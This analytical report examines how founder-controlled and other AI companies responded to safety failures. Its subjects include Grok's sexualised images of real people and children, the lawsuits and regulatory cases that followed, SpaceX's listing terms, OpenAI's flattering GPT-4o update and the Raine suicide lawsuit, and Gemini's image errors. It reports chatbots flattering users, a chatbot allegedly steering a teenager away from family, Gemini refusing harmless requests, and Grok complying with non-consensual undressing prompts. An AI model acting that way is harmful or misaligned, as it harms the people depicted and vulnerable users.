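Virginia alleges that most major AI developers had designed their products to refuse to make any sexualised images, to prevent people from creating them without consent, and that xAI chose not to. Its evidence includes Grok's published system prompt, which the state says placed few limits on sexual content. In the prompt, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and that some words for young people do not necessarily mean a minor.

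Few people at xAI seem to have been working on the problem. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. The paper compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of the year, or about 28 million per person even if the team had three members. The comparison is rough, because X had its own moderators and other engineers may have worked on safeguards. But a team that small could hardly have tested a new image editor properly before xAI released it to everyone.

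*New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026) reports the state's allegation that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk that Grok was prone to making such material, and that managers dismissed or ignored them. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) points out that the state's announcement does not date the warnings. Warnings from before December would be much more damaging to xAI than complaints made during the scandal. The allegation resembles Devin Kim's, and no court has ruled on either.

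### From the first reports to the technical limits

On 28 December Grok posted a sexualised image of two girls who appeared to be between 12 and 16. By 2 January xAI had said nothing about such images, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026). An "apology" circulated under Grok's name, but the chatbot had written it because a user asked for one, so it was not an admission by the company. Grok's references to a "rogue employee" in May were not an admission by the company either.

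Musk did not treat the images as an emergency. TechSpot reproduces a post of 1 January in which he wrote only "Perfect". He initially defended the right of X's users to generate whatever they liked within the law, according to Social Media Today. X's first formal position left Grok itself unchanged. Its safety account posted at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

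Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting British users. X replied in time and limited Grok's image editing to paying users that Friday.

The paywall did little to prevent abuse. Subscribers could still have Grok undress people in images, and Grok's website still produced graphic images for free, according to Futurism. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that even on X, people without a subscription could still edit images. Virginia argues that the change "simply made that generation profitable". A paywall that worked would attach payment details to each request, which might deter some abusers and help the police find others.

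Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines a few days later. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. British ministers raised the possibility of banning X, which Musk called an attack on free speech, according to Sky News' *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation 'ongoing'* (2026).

On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The change applied to all users, including subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Two days later, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand but not a court order. The letter gave xAI five days to confirm what steps it was taking.

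| Date | Outside pressure | Company action |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Consumer groups warn the American authorities about "spicy" mode | Keeps the mode |
| December 2025 | | Opens image editing to all users |
| 1–4 January 2026 | Press reports of sexualised images of children | Musk posts "Perfect"; X warns users against illegal prompts |
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X | |
| 9 January | Ofcom's deadline | X replies to Ofcom and limits image editing to paying users |
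| 10–12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom opens its investigation | |
| 14 January | California announces an investigation | X blocks edits that put real people in revealing clothing |
| Mid-January | The Philippines blocks Grok; California sends its letter (16 January) | Promises further safeguards |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | |
| Late January to early February | Malaysia, the Philippines and Indonesia lift their blocks | |

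The delay harmed the people in the pictures. If Grok produced sexualised images at a constant rate during the 11 days that the Center for Countering Digital Hate studied, it made about 1.6 million of them, including nearly 13,000 of children, between 3 and 8 January, after the press had reported the problem.

### What the order of events can prove

Rankin presents the limit to paying users as a response to the bans in Malaysia and Indonesia, but the limit came a day before the first ban. The bans therefore cannot have prompted it, though fear of a ban could have. California's letter cannot have caused the limits of 14 January because it arrived after them.

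X had probably begun work on the limits before California's attorney general disclosed an investigation, under pressure from Britain and the countries that had blocked Grok. Tech Digest's *Grok AI Blocks Sexualised Images of Real People as Regulatory Pressure Mounts* notes that the disclosure came only hours before X announced the limits, and engineers would normally need longer than that to build and test controls that vary by location. The paywall's timing more strongly suggests a response to a regulator, because it coincided with Ofcom's deadline. X had known that date for four days and had to have something to report.

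The pressures arrived together, so the dates don't show how much each one mattered. They also don't show what Musk would have done if regulators had not intervened. Newspapers were covering the images every day, and he may simply have changed his mind.

The form of X's limits is better evidence of its motives than their timing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X blocked the editing of real people's photographs everywhere, but blocked the generation of sexualised images of real people from scratch only where they were illegal. The location rule suggests that legal risk decided at least that part of the response, because a company that had concluded the images were wrong would have had no reason to keep making them wherever the law allowed. The worldwide block on editing, however, went further than any single regulator could require. Ofcom had pointed out that British law did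 not oblige X to restrict what people in other countries could see.

xAI had shown in July 2025 that it could shut off a feature in a day. In January it could have suspended image editing until safeguards were ready, but it first put the feature behind a paywall. The two cases are easier to compare than cases from different firms because they involve the same company, chatbot and founder. Musk had shown no wish to keep the Hitler posts in July, but he defended the image tool.

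### Images after January

The limits reduced the number of images on X but did not stop Grok from making them. After X's announcement, nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot with photographs and told it that the people in them had not consented. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that Grok still produced such images. In the first round, it did so for 45 of 55 prompts, according to Malwarebytes, a security company. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had said that the person was vulnerable or that the pictures would humiliate them. In a second round, Grok did so for 29 of 43 prompts.

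The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts, the difference could easily be chance. The reporters also designed their prompts to resemble abuse, so the rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary users got such images. They do show that Grok often complied even when told about the lack of consent. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Reuters also found Grok's public account on X was no longer producing as many of these images.

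Reuters published these results on 3 February, within days of Indonesia lifting its block. The three governments had accepted the company's promises of better safeguards and lifted their blocks before anyone had shown that the safeguards worked.

X was also slow to remove what Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still available on X, according to Engadget. If the sample was representative, nearly 7,000 such images would still have been available.

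Later checks still found sexualised images, but fewer. In the spring, NBC News found dozens of new sexualised images of real women that users had posted on X over the previous month. In June, WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's own site. xAI removed those deepfakes, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Dozens in a month is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands a day in early January, but NBC News counted only the images its reporters came across, and nobody has published a second random sample.

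### Users' fault or the designer's

xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames users. In a statement after Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026, it called sexual content involving minors abhorrent and said that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok. It said it suspends accounts, reports offenders to the police and wants them prosecuted. In July 2026 it also took a user to court itself.

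This defence has some merit. The users chose the photographs and wrote the requests, and in many places they were committing a crime. In Britain, it has been an offence since 6 February 2026 to make or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. Prosecutions could deter determined users who would respond to a software filter by looking for another tool.

But when Reuters' reporters gave the same prompts to AI systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta, all of them refused. xAI could therefore have prevented much of the harm, whatever users asked for. Its first technical step still let subscribers make the images, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it acted promptly. Blaming users had not persuaded the authorities in the Autopilot and Meta chatbot cases.

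Suing individuals is also poorly suited to a problem of this scale. If only one in a thousand of the images from those 11 days had led to a case, there would have been 3,000 lawsuits.

### The European investigations

Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal images before changing its service, took steps to keep them from British users and removed them quickly. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment firms to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

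Britain's Online Safety Act applies more readily to X than to Grok. Ofcom explained on 3 February that the act covers what users share with one another, search results and pornography, but generally not an image that a chatbot makes for one person in private. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. X's own limits applied to Grok's account on the social network, so the separate app could still undress people in images. Also on 3 February, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened an inquiry into whether X and xAI used people's personal data lawfully and built adequate safeguards.

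In February and March, Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and Grok using their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that accounts that had not proved their age had been able to see some of the pornography behind X's age checks. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom added that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the investigation, so the repair does not show that Grok had improved.

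Nine months after opening its case on the images, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional decision. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) included the finding that Grok ignored statements about consent in its account of the October update, but that finding came from Reuters' tests in the winter.

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which it had already used to fine X over its blue checkmarks. The act requires yearly risk reports. X has filed three, and none assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle, who studied them. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

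Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have covered it in its risk assessment in either case. X might argue that Grok is a separate product from another company. Vergnolle's reading seems reasonable for the version that replied to posts on X from its own account, but it is less obvious for the standalone app. If the Commission disagreed with her, a platform could avoid assessing its riskiest feature by having a sister company supply it.

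The Commission can also establish a failure like X's silence about Grok from documents, without proving how many images Grok made or who asked for them. But the case was still open in December 2026, more than ten months after it began. Vergnolle notes that the American government is pressing the EU to enforce the law less strictly. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December, and she questions whether new rules will achieve much if the Commission does not enforce the old ones.

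France's inquiry is criminal and concerns Musk's own conduct. Prosecutors suspect that he encouraged the controversy over the images to inflate X's value, according to a March 2026 Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. No court has examined this suspicion. If it is correct, the scandal would have been useful to Musk, and the bad publicity that usually pushes firms to act would have discouraged action.

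### The American suits

American states have mostly relied on consumer protection law, which lets them challenge what a company told the public about its safeguards. Virginia and Oregon filed separate but similar suits on 23 November 2026. Virginia alleges that X made false or misleading statements in January when it said it had stopped the editing of real people's images, because users could still edit them through Grok's app and website. It also alleges that the companies were slow to act when users openly traded ways around the remaining limits. The city of Baltimore has also sued over the images.

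Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, the profits from the alleged conduct and an order against further violations. Both suits draw heavily on press investigations, as Rankin notes, so they add little independent evidence about what happened inside xAI. Discovery could produce more, as it did in New Mexico's case against Meta.

New Mexico sued on 1 December, in the court system that had already ruled against Meta. Willis (2026) reports in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* that the 83-page complaint names Musk himself as a defendant, along with xAI, X, SpaceX and two related companies. The state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of New Mexicans, some of them children, and that xAI trained Grok on photographs from X without notice or consent.

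New Mexico is seeking $5,000 for each wilful violation, so the total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it counted one violation for each of fifty images, the total would be $250,000, a small sum for a company of xAI's size. If it counted as many violations as the jury did in the state's child safety case against Meta, the total would be $375 million.

Naming Musk as a defendant could matter more than the sum. Paying $375 million himself would cost him as much as a loss of about $940 million at a company in which he owned 40%. That is still small relative to his fortune, but in a personal case he could also have to testify and hand over his messages. The state must still prove that he was responsible for decisions about the safeguards, and his posts on X may not be enough.

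### Musk's part in the delay

An explanation of these images should start with what each founder wanted from his product, because founder control alone does not account for them. Zuckerberg controls Meta at least as firmly as Musk controls xAI, but Meta's system refused the prompts that Grok accepted. Musk had marketed Grok as a chatbot that would answer "spicy" questions that other chatbots refused, and he saw restrictions on it as a free speech issue.

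The owner's control probably affected how long the company kept the feature. After he had posted "Perfect", staff had little reason to think that removing it was urgent, and there was nobody above him to order it. He probably benefited personally from keeping the tool. In that case, the model of the founder's choice predicts a slow response that speeds up as the expected penalties grow, which is broadly what happened in January.

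Commercial motives could have produced the same result. Virginia says xAI stripped out standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. If so, Musk was seeking growth that would benefit all shareholders, and some of them may have been content to let him. A hired manager at a struggling company might also have taken the risk. But a hired manager who treated sexualised images of real people lightly in public, in the middle of a scandal, would probably have had to answer to a board.

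### Response record

| Point | Grok's sexualised images |
|---|---|
| Time to first action | Limited image editing to paying users on 9 January 2026, a week after press reports of images of children. Blocked such edits for all users of X on 14 January. |
| Whether the cause was fixed | Partly. X restricted Grok's account on the social network, but the standalone app and website could still produce the images. |
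| Whether the fix held | Partly. The flood on X subsided, but Reuters, NBC News and WIRED found new or remaining images between February and June 2026. |
| What was admitted | Indian officials said that X "accepted its mistake", according to BABL AI's *Ofcom Opens Probe into X as Global Regulators Move Against Grok*. Elsewhere the company blamed "bad actors" among its users. |
| Who or what changed | Grok's restrictions on image editing. Musk stayed in charge and is now a defendant in New Mexico. |

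## The SpaceX share listing of 2026

In June 2026, five months after X restricted Grok's sexualised images of real people, SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time. xAI had been part of SpaceX since February, so anyone who bought the shares was also buying a stake in xAI. Open MIC had argued on 20 May that investors have the most leverage while a company is still writing its listing terms, so those who wanted xAI to take safety more seriously would rarely have a better chance to ask.

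SpaceX needed investors' money. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $10.1 billion on capital investments, including $7.7 billion on AI, while its operations brought in $1.0 billion. At that rate, its $15.9 billion in cash would have covered the gap for about five months. It was still in a stronger position than WeWork had been before its failed listing, partly because Anthropic, a competitor, had agreed in May to buy computing capacity from it for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side could later end the deal with 90 days' notice.

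### Musk's share of the votes

News reports gave Musk anywhere from 79% to 85.1% of the votes, but the share counts in SpaceX's prospectus of 3 June explain most of the differences. Public investors bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes and belong mostly to Musk. After the sale of 555.6 million new shares, there would be 7,380 million Class A shares and 5,696 million Class B shares. Musk would hold 849 million of the first and 5,219 million of the second, so his share of the votes would be

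(849 + 10 × 5,219)/(7,380 + 10 × 5,696) ≈ 82.4%

The banks that ran the sale later used an option to sell another 83 million shares, which reduced his share to 82.3%.

The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put Musk's share of the votes at 79% in April. The share counts give the same result without the new shares or the stock that Musk can vote but has not yet earned. The 85.1% in the 20 May filing, which investingLive reported, includes that unearned stock and his options on another 350 million Class B shares, but not the new shares.

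Musk can vote all of the unearned stock before he earns it. He will earn most of it only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depends on SpaceX reaching certain market values and building data centres in space.

If SpaceX sells more stock, Musk's control will barely weaken. Provided he and the other insiders keep their shares, the company would have to repeat the June sale about 65 times before he fell below half of the votes. Even then he would control the board, because Class B holders vote separately to elect 51% of the directors. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chair. SpaceX also planned to use some of the exemptions available to controlled companies.

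In 2024 Musk wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla, a share he said would not let him control the company "even if I go bonkers", as Gould and Ludlow recall in *SpaceX said to weigh dual-class IPO shares to empower Musk* (2026). His larger share of the votes at SpaceX would give him that control.

### Two letters before the sale

Levine, DiNapoli and Frost wrote to Musk on 13 May on behalf of public pension funds in New York and California with more than $1 trillion in assets (*Letter to SpaceX re*, 2026). They wanted one vote per share and a chair other than the chief executive, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Accused Of Building 'Most Management-Favorable' IPO Structure At SpaceX* (2026). Reuters reported that they also objected to Musk's veto over his own removal and to limits on shareholders' lawsuits. The objections in these accounts concern shareholders' rights, not the safety of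 Grok.

In the other letter, several AI safety nonprofits warned investors of "unpriced risks" at xAI, according to WIRED. One of the nonprofits was Guidelight AI Standards, founded by former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley. Their examples included Grok's "white genocide" answers and its sexualised images, which at least 37 attorneys general had written to the company about. The nonprofits also criticised xAI for not publishing detailed plans to limit the use of its models in cyberattacks. Hedley told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices "nearly across the board" among leading developers.

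The nonprofits wanted SpaceX to tell investors whether xAI would keep developing frontier models, the most capable kind, because the deal with Anthropic had left this unclear. If so, they wanted a public plan for safety and governance. They also acknowledged some progress, including xAI's agreement to let the American government test more of its models before release.

Neither letter appears to have changed the listing terms. Wang had reported the ten-vote shares and the restrictions on lawsuits in April, from excerpts of the draft filing. Tully's *‘It’s crazy’* (2026) found that the filing of 20 May contained every provision the pension officials had criticised, and the main ones were still there on 3 June. On 11 June, the day SpaceX set its share price, a coalition of 13 state financial officers still objected to the share structure and the board's lack of independence, according to the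 Maryland Comptroller's *Comptroller joins coalition urging SpaceX to strengthen governance ahead of IPO* (2026).

SpaceX partly answered the safety letter in its prospectus, whether or not it meant to. It wrote that it was training Grok 5 and expected to build larger models, so xAI was still developing frontier AI. It would probably have told investors this even without the letter, since it was asking them to pay for the computers. It also warned about Grok but did not offer a new safety plan.

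The nonprofits that concentrated on safety had far less money to withhold than the pension officials, who concentrated on votes. Large investors would have had to make safety a condition of buying to change xAI's conduct through the sale, and there is no public sign that any did.

### How SpaceX described Grok's failures

In its prospectus, which has to warn buyers about risks, SpaceX wrote that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes "present heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It disclosed investigations and lawsuits over "allegations that our AI products were used to create nonconsensual explicit images" or sexualised content showing children.

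SpaceX warned that regulators could impose penalties, including "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". This probably refers to the countries that blocked Grok in January. The open cases included an Irish inquiry, begun in February, into whether Grok's use of Europeans' personal data broke EU privacy law. SpaceX added that Apple and Google could remove its apps from their stores if it broke their rules.

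SpaceX was more candid with investors than Facebook had been about Cambridge Analytica. It acknowledged that it had already lost access to markets and that people had misused its AI. But it called the sexualised images allegations, months after X had restricted Grok because of them. It also kept "Spicy" mode, which it said gave users "greater flexibility and control".

These warnings may protect SpaceX more than the public. They make it harder for an investor who loses money because of Grok to argue that the company hid the danger, but they do not oblige SpaceX to reduce that danger.

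### Lawsuits in Texas and Delaware

SpaceX's bylaws adopt several restrictions on shareholders that Texas introduced in 2025. One requires a shareholder or group to own at least 3% of the company's shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price, to bring a derivative suit. Tully concluded that only Musk was likely to own enough, but shareholders can combine their holdings. Even so, a group made up only of people who bought in the listing would need about 62% of the shares sold. The pension funds behind the first letter would have to put about 5% of their $1 trillion in assets into SpaceX to reach the threshold.

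The suit against Meta's directors over Cambridge Analytica began with one shareholder's complaint, which a 3% rule would almost certainly have blocked. SpaceX says a federal court has upheld a similar rule at another Texas company, though shareholders could challenge it again.

A group that reached 3% would also have to prove that a director or officer breached a duty through fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. Ordinary carelessness about a chatbot's safety would not be enough. The case would be stronger with evidence that directors knew Grok was producing illegal images and allowed it to continue.

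Shareholders must take most disputes to the Texas Business Court, where they have no right to a jury and cannot bring class actions. Under the June prospectus, arbitration is a fallback for cases that another court refuses to send to the Business Court, although Tully described it as compulsory for all shareholder claims. SpaceX believes this state court can hear certain federal securities claims, but acknowledged that this view is untested.

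The bylaws also limit shareholder proposals other than director nominations. Anyone making a proposal must hold 3% of the voting shares for six months and seek support from the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Because the other shareholders together have less than 18% of the votes, nobody can meet that condition without approaching Musk. Facebook's 2019 vote on an independent chair at least showed how unhappy outside shareholders were, but a similar proposal at SpaceX would probably never reach a vote.

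Delaware, where SpaceX was incorporated until February 2024, sets no minimum stake for a derivative suit, but in 2025 it too limited suits against controllers. The new law protects most deals between a company and its controller from challenge if either a committee of independent directors or a majority of the other shareholders' votes properly approves them. Courts previously required both approvals before deferring to such a deal, and buyouts of minority shareholders still need both for protection.

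That change has little bearing on safety, because a chatbot failure is not a deal with the founder. Another part of the law may matter more because it limits which internal records shareholders can inspect, and they often need those records to find out whether directors ignored warnings.

The restrictions in both states apply to shareholders. They do not stop the people in Grok's images from suing, or regulators from imposing fines.

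### The price of control and of safety

SpaceX priced its shares at $135 on 11 June, which valued the company at $1.77 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX finalizes blockbuster IPO price at 135 per share*. The shares opened at $150 the next day and closed at $160.95, 19% above the offer price, according to Space Foundation's *SpaceX IPO closes higher than 160 per share* (2026). The banks used their full option to sell extra shares, which brought the total raised to about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

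Buyers may still have paid less than they would have for shares with equal votes. Nobody can observe what those shares would have cost, and newly listed stock often rises on its first day whatever its voting rights. Masulis and colleagues' estimate of 3.7 cents on the dollar allows a rough guess. If it is applied to the gap between Musk's ratio of votes to equity and the ratio of 1 that equal votes would give, his control would make the cash from the listing worth about $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion less.

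That is at most 0.2% of the company's value, far too little to detect in a price that rose 19% in a day. The full discount could be larger, because this estimate covers only the new cash. The original finding also came from much smaller companies.

A discount for safety risk would be just as hard to see. SpaceX had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025. If regulators could base fines on all of it, the maximum would be about $1.1 billion under the Digital Services Act and $1.9 billion under Britain's Online Safety Act. An investor who was certain SpaceX would pay both maximum fines would have taken about 23 cents off a $135 share. Private lawsuits, lost customers or removal from app stores could cost more. But a buyer could have agreed with everything in the nonprofits' letter and still thought the shares were worth the price.

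The share price therefore suggests that investors did not expect xAI's failures to cost SpaceX much compared with what the rest of the company might earn, but it does not show whether they believed xAI was safe.

### Whether investors accepted the terms

Defenders of the listing can argue that investors knew the terms and could have bought something else. The filing had been public for three weeks, and newspapers had reported the pension officials' objections. SpaceX also warned that it was "highly dependent" on Musk and that losing him could seriously harm the business. Buyers who agreed may have seen little value in the power to dismiss him, and some may have preferred that nobody else had it.

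This is a good argument about fairness to investors, although they may have consented with less thought than it suggests. SpaceX was reportedly planning to sell 30% of the shares to individual investors, who have little ability to negotiate. Joseph Lucoski, a securities lawyer, told Tully that stock exchanges would normally resist such one-sided terms but were going along because "everyone's vying to get a part of it". A pension fund that refused to buy would have missed the first day's gain, and other investors would have bought the shares instead.

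The argument is much weaker for public safety. Investors can accept the risk that Musk will lose their money, but the people whose photographs Grok altered had no part in the sale, and investors cannot accept a risk on their behalf.

### Response record

| Point | SpaceX's response to the letters |
|---|---|
| Time to first action | None found. The main terms that the pension officials criticised on 13 May were still in the prospectus of 3 June. |
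| Whether the cause was fixed | No. SpaceX kept its share structure and Grok's "Spicy" mode. |
| Whether the fix held | There was no fix to assess. |
| What was admitted | SpaceX said that some of Grok's modes carried heightened risks and that it had lost access to markets, but it described the sexualised images as allegations. |
| Who or what changed | Nobody. Musk stayed chief executive and chair, with about 82% of the votes. |

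## How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic responded under other forms of control

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete directly with Meta and xAI, but none of them has a founder who can decide a shareholder vote alone. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, two founders together can outvote everyone else at Google's parent company, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. If founder control makes companies slow or evasive after a safety failure, these three should generally respond better than Meta and xAI.

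### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to the nonprofit, so its duty was to OpenAI's mission of safe and widely beneficial AI, not to investors. Three outside directors and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, made the decision. The other two directors were Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day.

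Altman had no direct equity in OpenAI and no votes to replace the directors. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, had no board seat and learned of his dismissal only minutes before the public did.

Altman came back because almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. On Monday Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might take those jobs unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Besides their loyalty to Altman, employees had a financial motive, because investors had been about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. By late Tuesday the board had agreed to Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

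At both Uber and OpenAI, the people the company depended on mattered more than who held the shares. Travis Kalanick lost his job at Uber despite his extra votes when his allies deserted him, while Altman, who had no votes, kept his at OpenAI because his allies stayed.

OpenAI's board did not dismiss Altman in response to a public safety failure. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Even on her account, the dispute was about whether the board could supervise him, not about a product that had harmed someone.

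The episode probably weakened the threat of dismissal at OpenAI. In the model of the founder's choice, a founder with no equity makes a fix when

*L* + *qJ* > *B*

Fines, lost business and the cost of the fix all drop out of the model, so only personal liability and the fear of dismissal can outweigh Altman's private benefit from refusing. After November 2023, the chance of dismissal, *q*, was probably close to zero. The model is too simple, since Altman surely cares whether OpenAI succeeds, but it suggests that a lawsuit against him personally could matter more than a fine on the company.

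### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. That weekend users posted examples of the model praising absurd business plans and congratulating people who said they had stopped taking their medication.

Altman acknowledged the problem on Sunday, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

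OpenAI published an unusually full explanation on 2 May. Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the model towards higher scores. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Combined with other changes, the new score weakened the effect of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

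The update had passed OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users had liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery, so OpenAI relied on the positive results and released it. The company called this "the wrong call". It promised to test for flattery before future releases, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let volunteers try some updates early.

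xAI's response to Grok's praise for Hitler, two months later, was similar. Both companies withdrew the faulty version, apologised and published a technical cause. xAI was faster, at 16 hours against OpenAI's three days, although its failure was also much easier to recognise. On this evidence, a company without founder control is no quicker to reverse a bad update.

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was still agreeable, and many users had grown attached to it. When OpenAI replaced it in August 2025 with GPT-5, which it described as less flattering, customers protested, and the company gave paying users access to GPT-4o again within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. The risk of losing customers also puts pressure on founder-controlled companies, but in this case customers wanted the riskier product.

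### The Raine lawsuit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had killed himself that April, two weeks before the flattering update, after months of conversations with GPT-4o. His parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. They also allege that OpenAI cut short its safety tests in 2024 to release GPT-4o ahead of a Google product. They later added an allegation that OpenAI had twice loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm.

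On the day of the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. This was significant because people in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours.

OpenAI released parental controls on 29 September, 34 days after the suit. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress. The teenager had to accept the link and could later end it, though OpenAI would then notify the parent. The company also began passing sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before answering, and started work on software to estimate users' ages.

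Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025 and had not released them by late January 2026. OpenAI delivered a similar safeguard much sooner, but it also faced a lawsuit over a child's death.

That October OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also tested its models on conversations about suicide that were designed to be difficult. By its own assessment, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version.

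In court, OpenAI argued that Adam Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Tesla has blamed drivers and xAI has blamed users in much the same way, so this defence is evidently not limited to companies with a controlling founder. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. The attorneys general borrowed their legal approach from New Mexico's case against Meta.

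### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. Its leaders said this was necessary to attract more investment. Critics argued that the plan was illegal and asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit's chairman announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

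The two attorneys general were still reviewing OpenAI's revised restructuring plan when the Raines sued. On 5 September they wrote to the company about deaths linked to chatbots and made clear they expected it to improve safety. OpenAI needed them not to oppose the plan, so they could ask for changes that a court might take years to order.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, on terms that included several safety conditions:

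- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business, which became a public benefit corporation.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
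- The committee's chair, then the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the business's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The committee can halt a release, which is a stronger power than any in Facebook's 2019 privacy order. That order required a review of new products but let managers decide whether to launch them. Nobody at SpaceX has comparable power over Musk.

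The conditions have a weakness, though, because most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business they were supervising. Even the strongest formal power had proved inadequate in 2023, when the board used its right to dismiss the chief executive but could not make the decision last a week.

### Google's pause of images of people

Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, but neither has held an executive post since December 2019. Sundar Pichai, a hired manager, runs both Google and Alphabet. Other shareholders cannot remove him over the founders' objection, so he is protected as long as he keeps the founders' confidence.

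In February 2024 Google added image generation to its chatbot, Gemini. Within three weeks people were sharing pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms and of America's founders as people of colour. Google acknowledged the errors on 21 February, and the next day it stopped Gemini from making any images of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained on 23 February that two things had gone wrong. First, Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, so that requests for a footballer would not always produce someone of the same ethnicity, but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as historical ones. Second, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

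Pichai told staff the following week that the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised changes to testing and launch procedures. Brin said in March that Google had "definitely messed up" and blamed a lack of thorough testing. A manager and a controlling founder had both publicly accepted fault within about two weeks.

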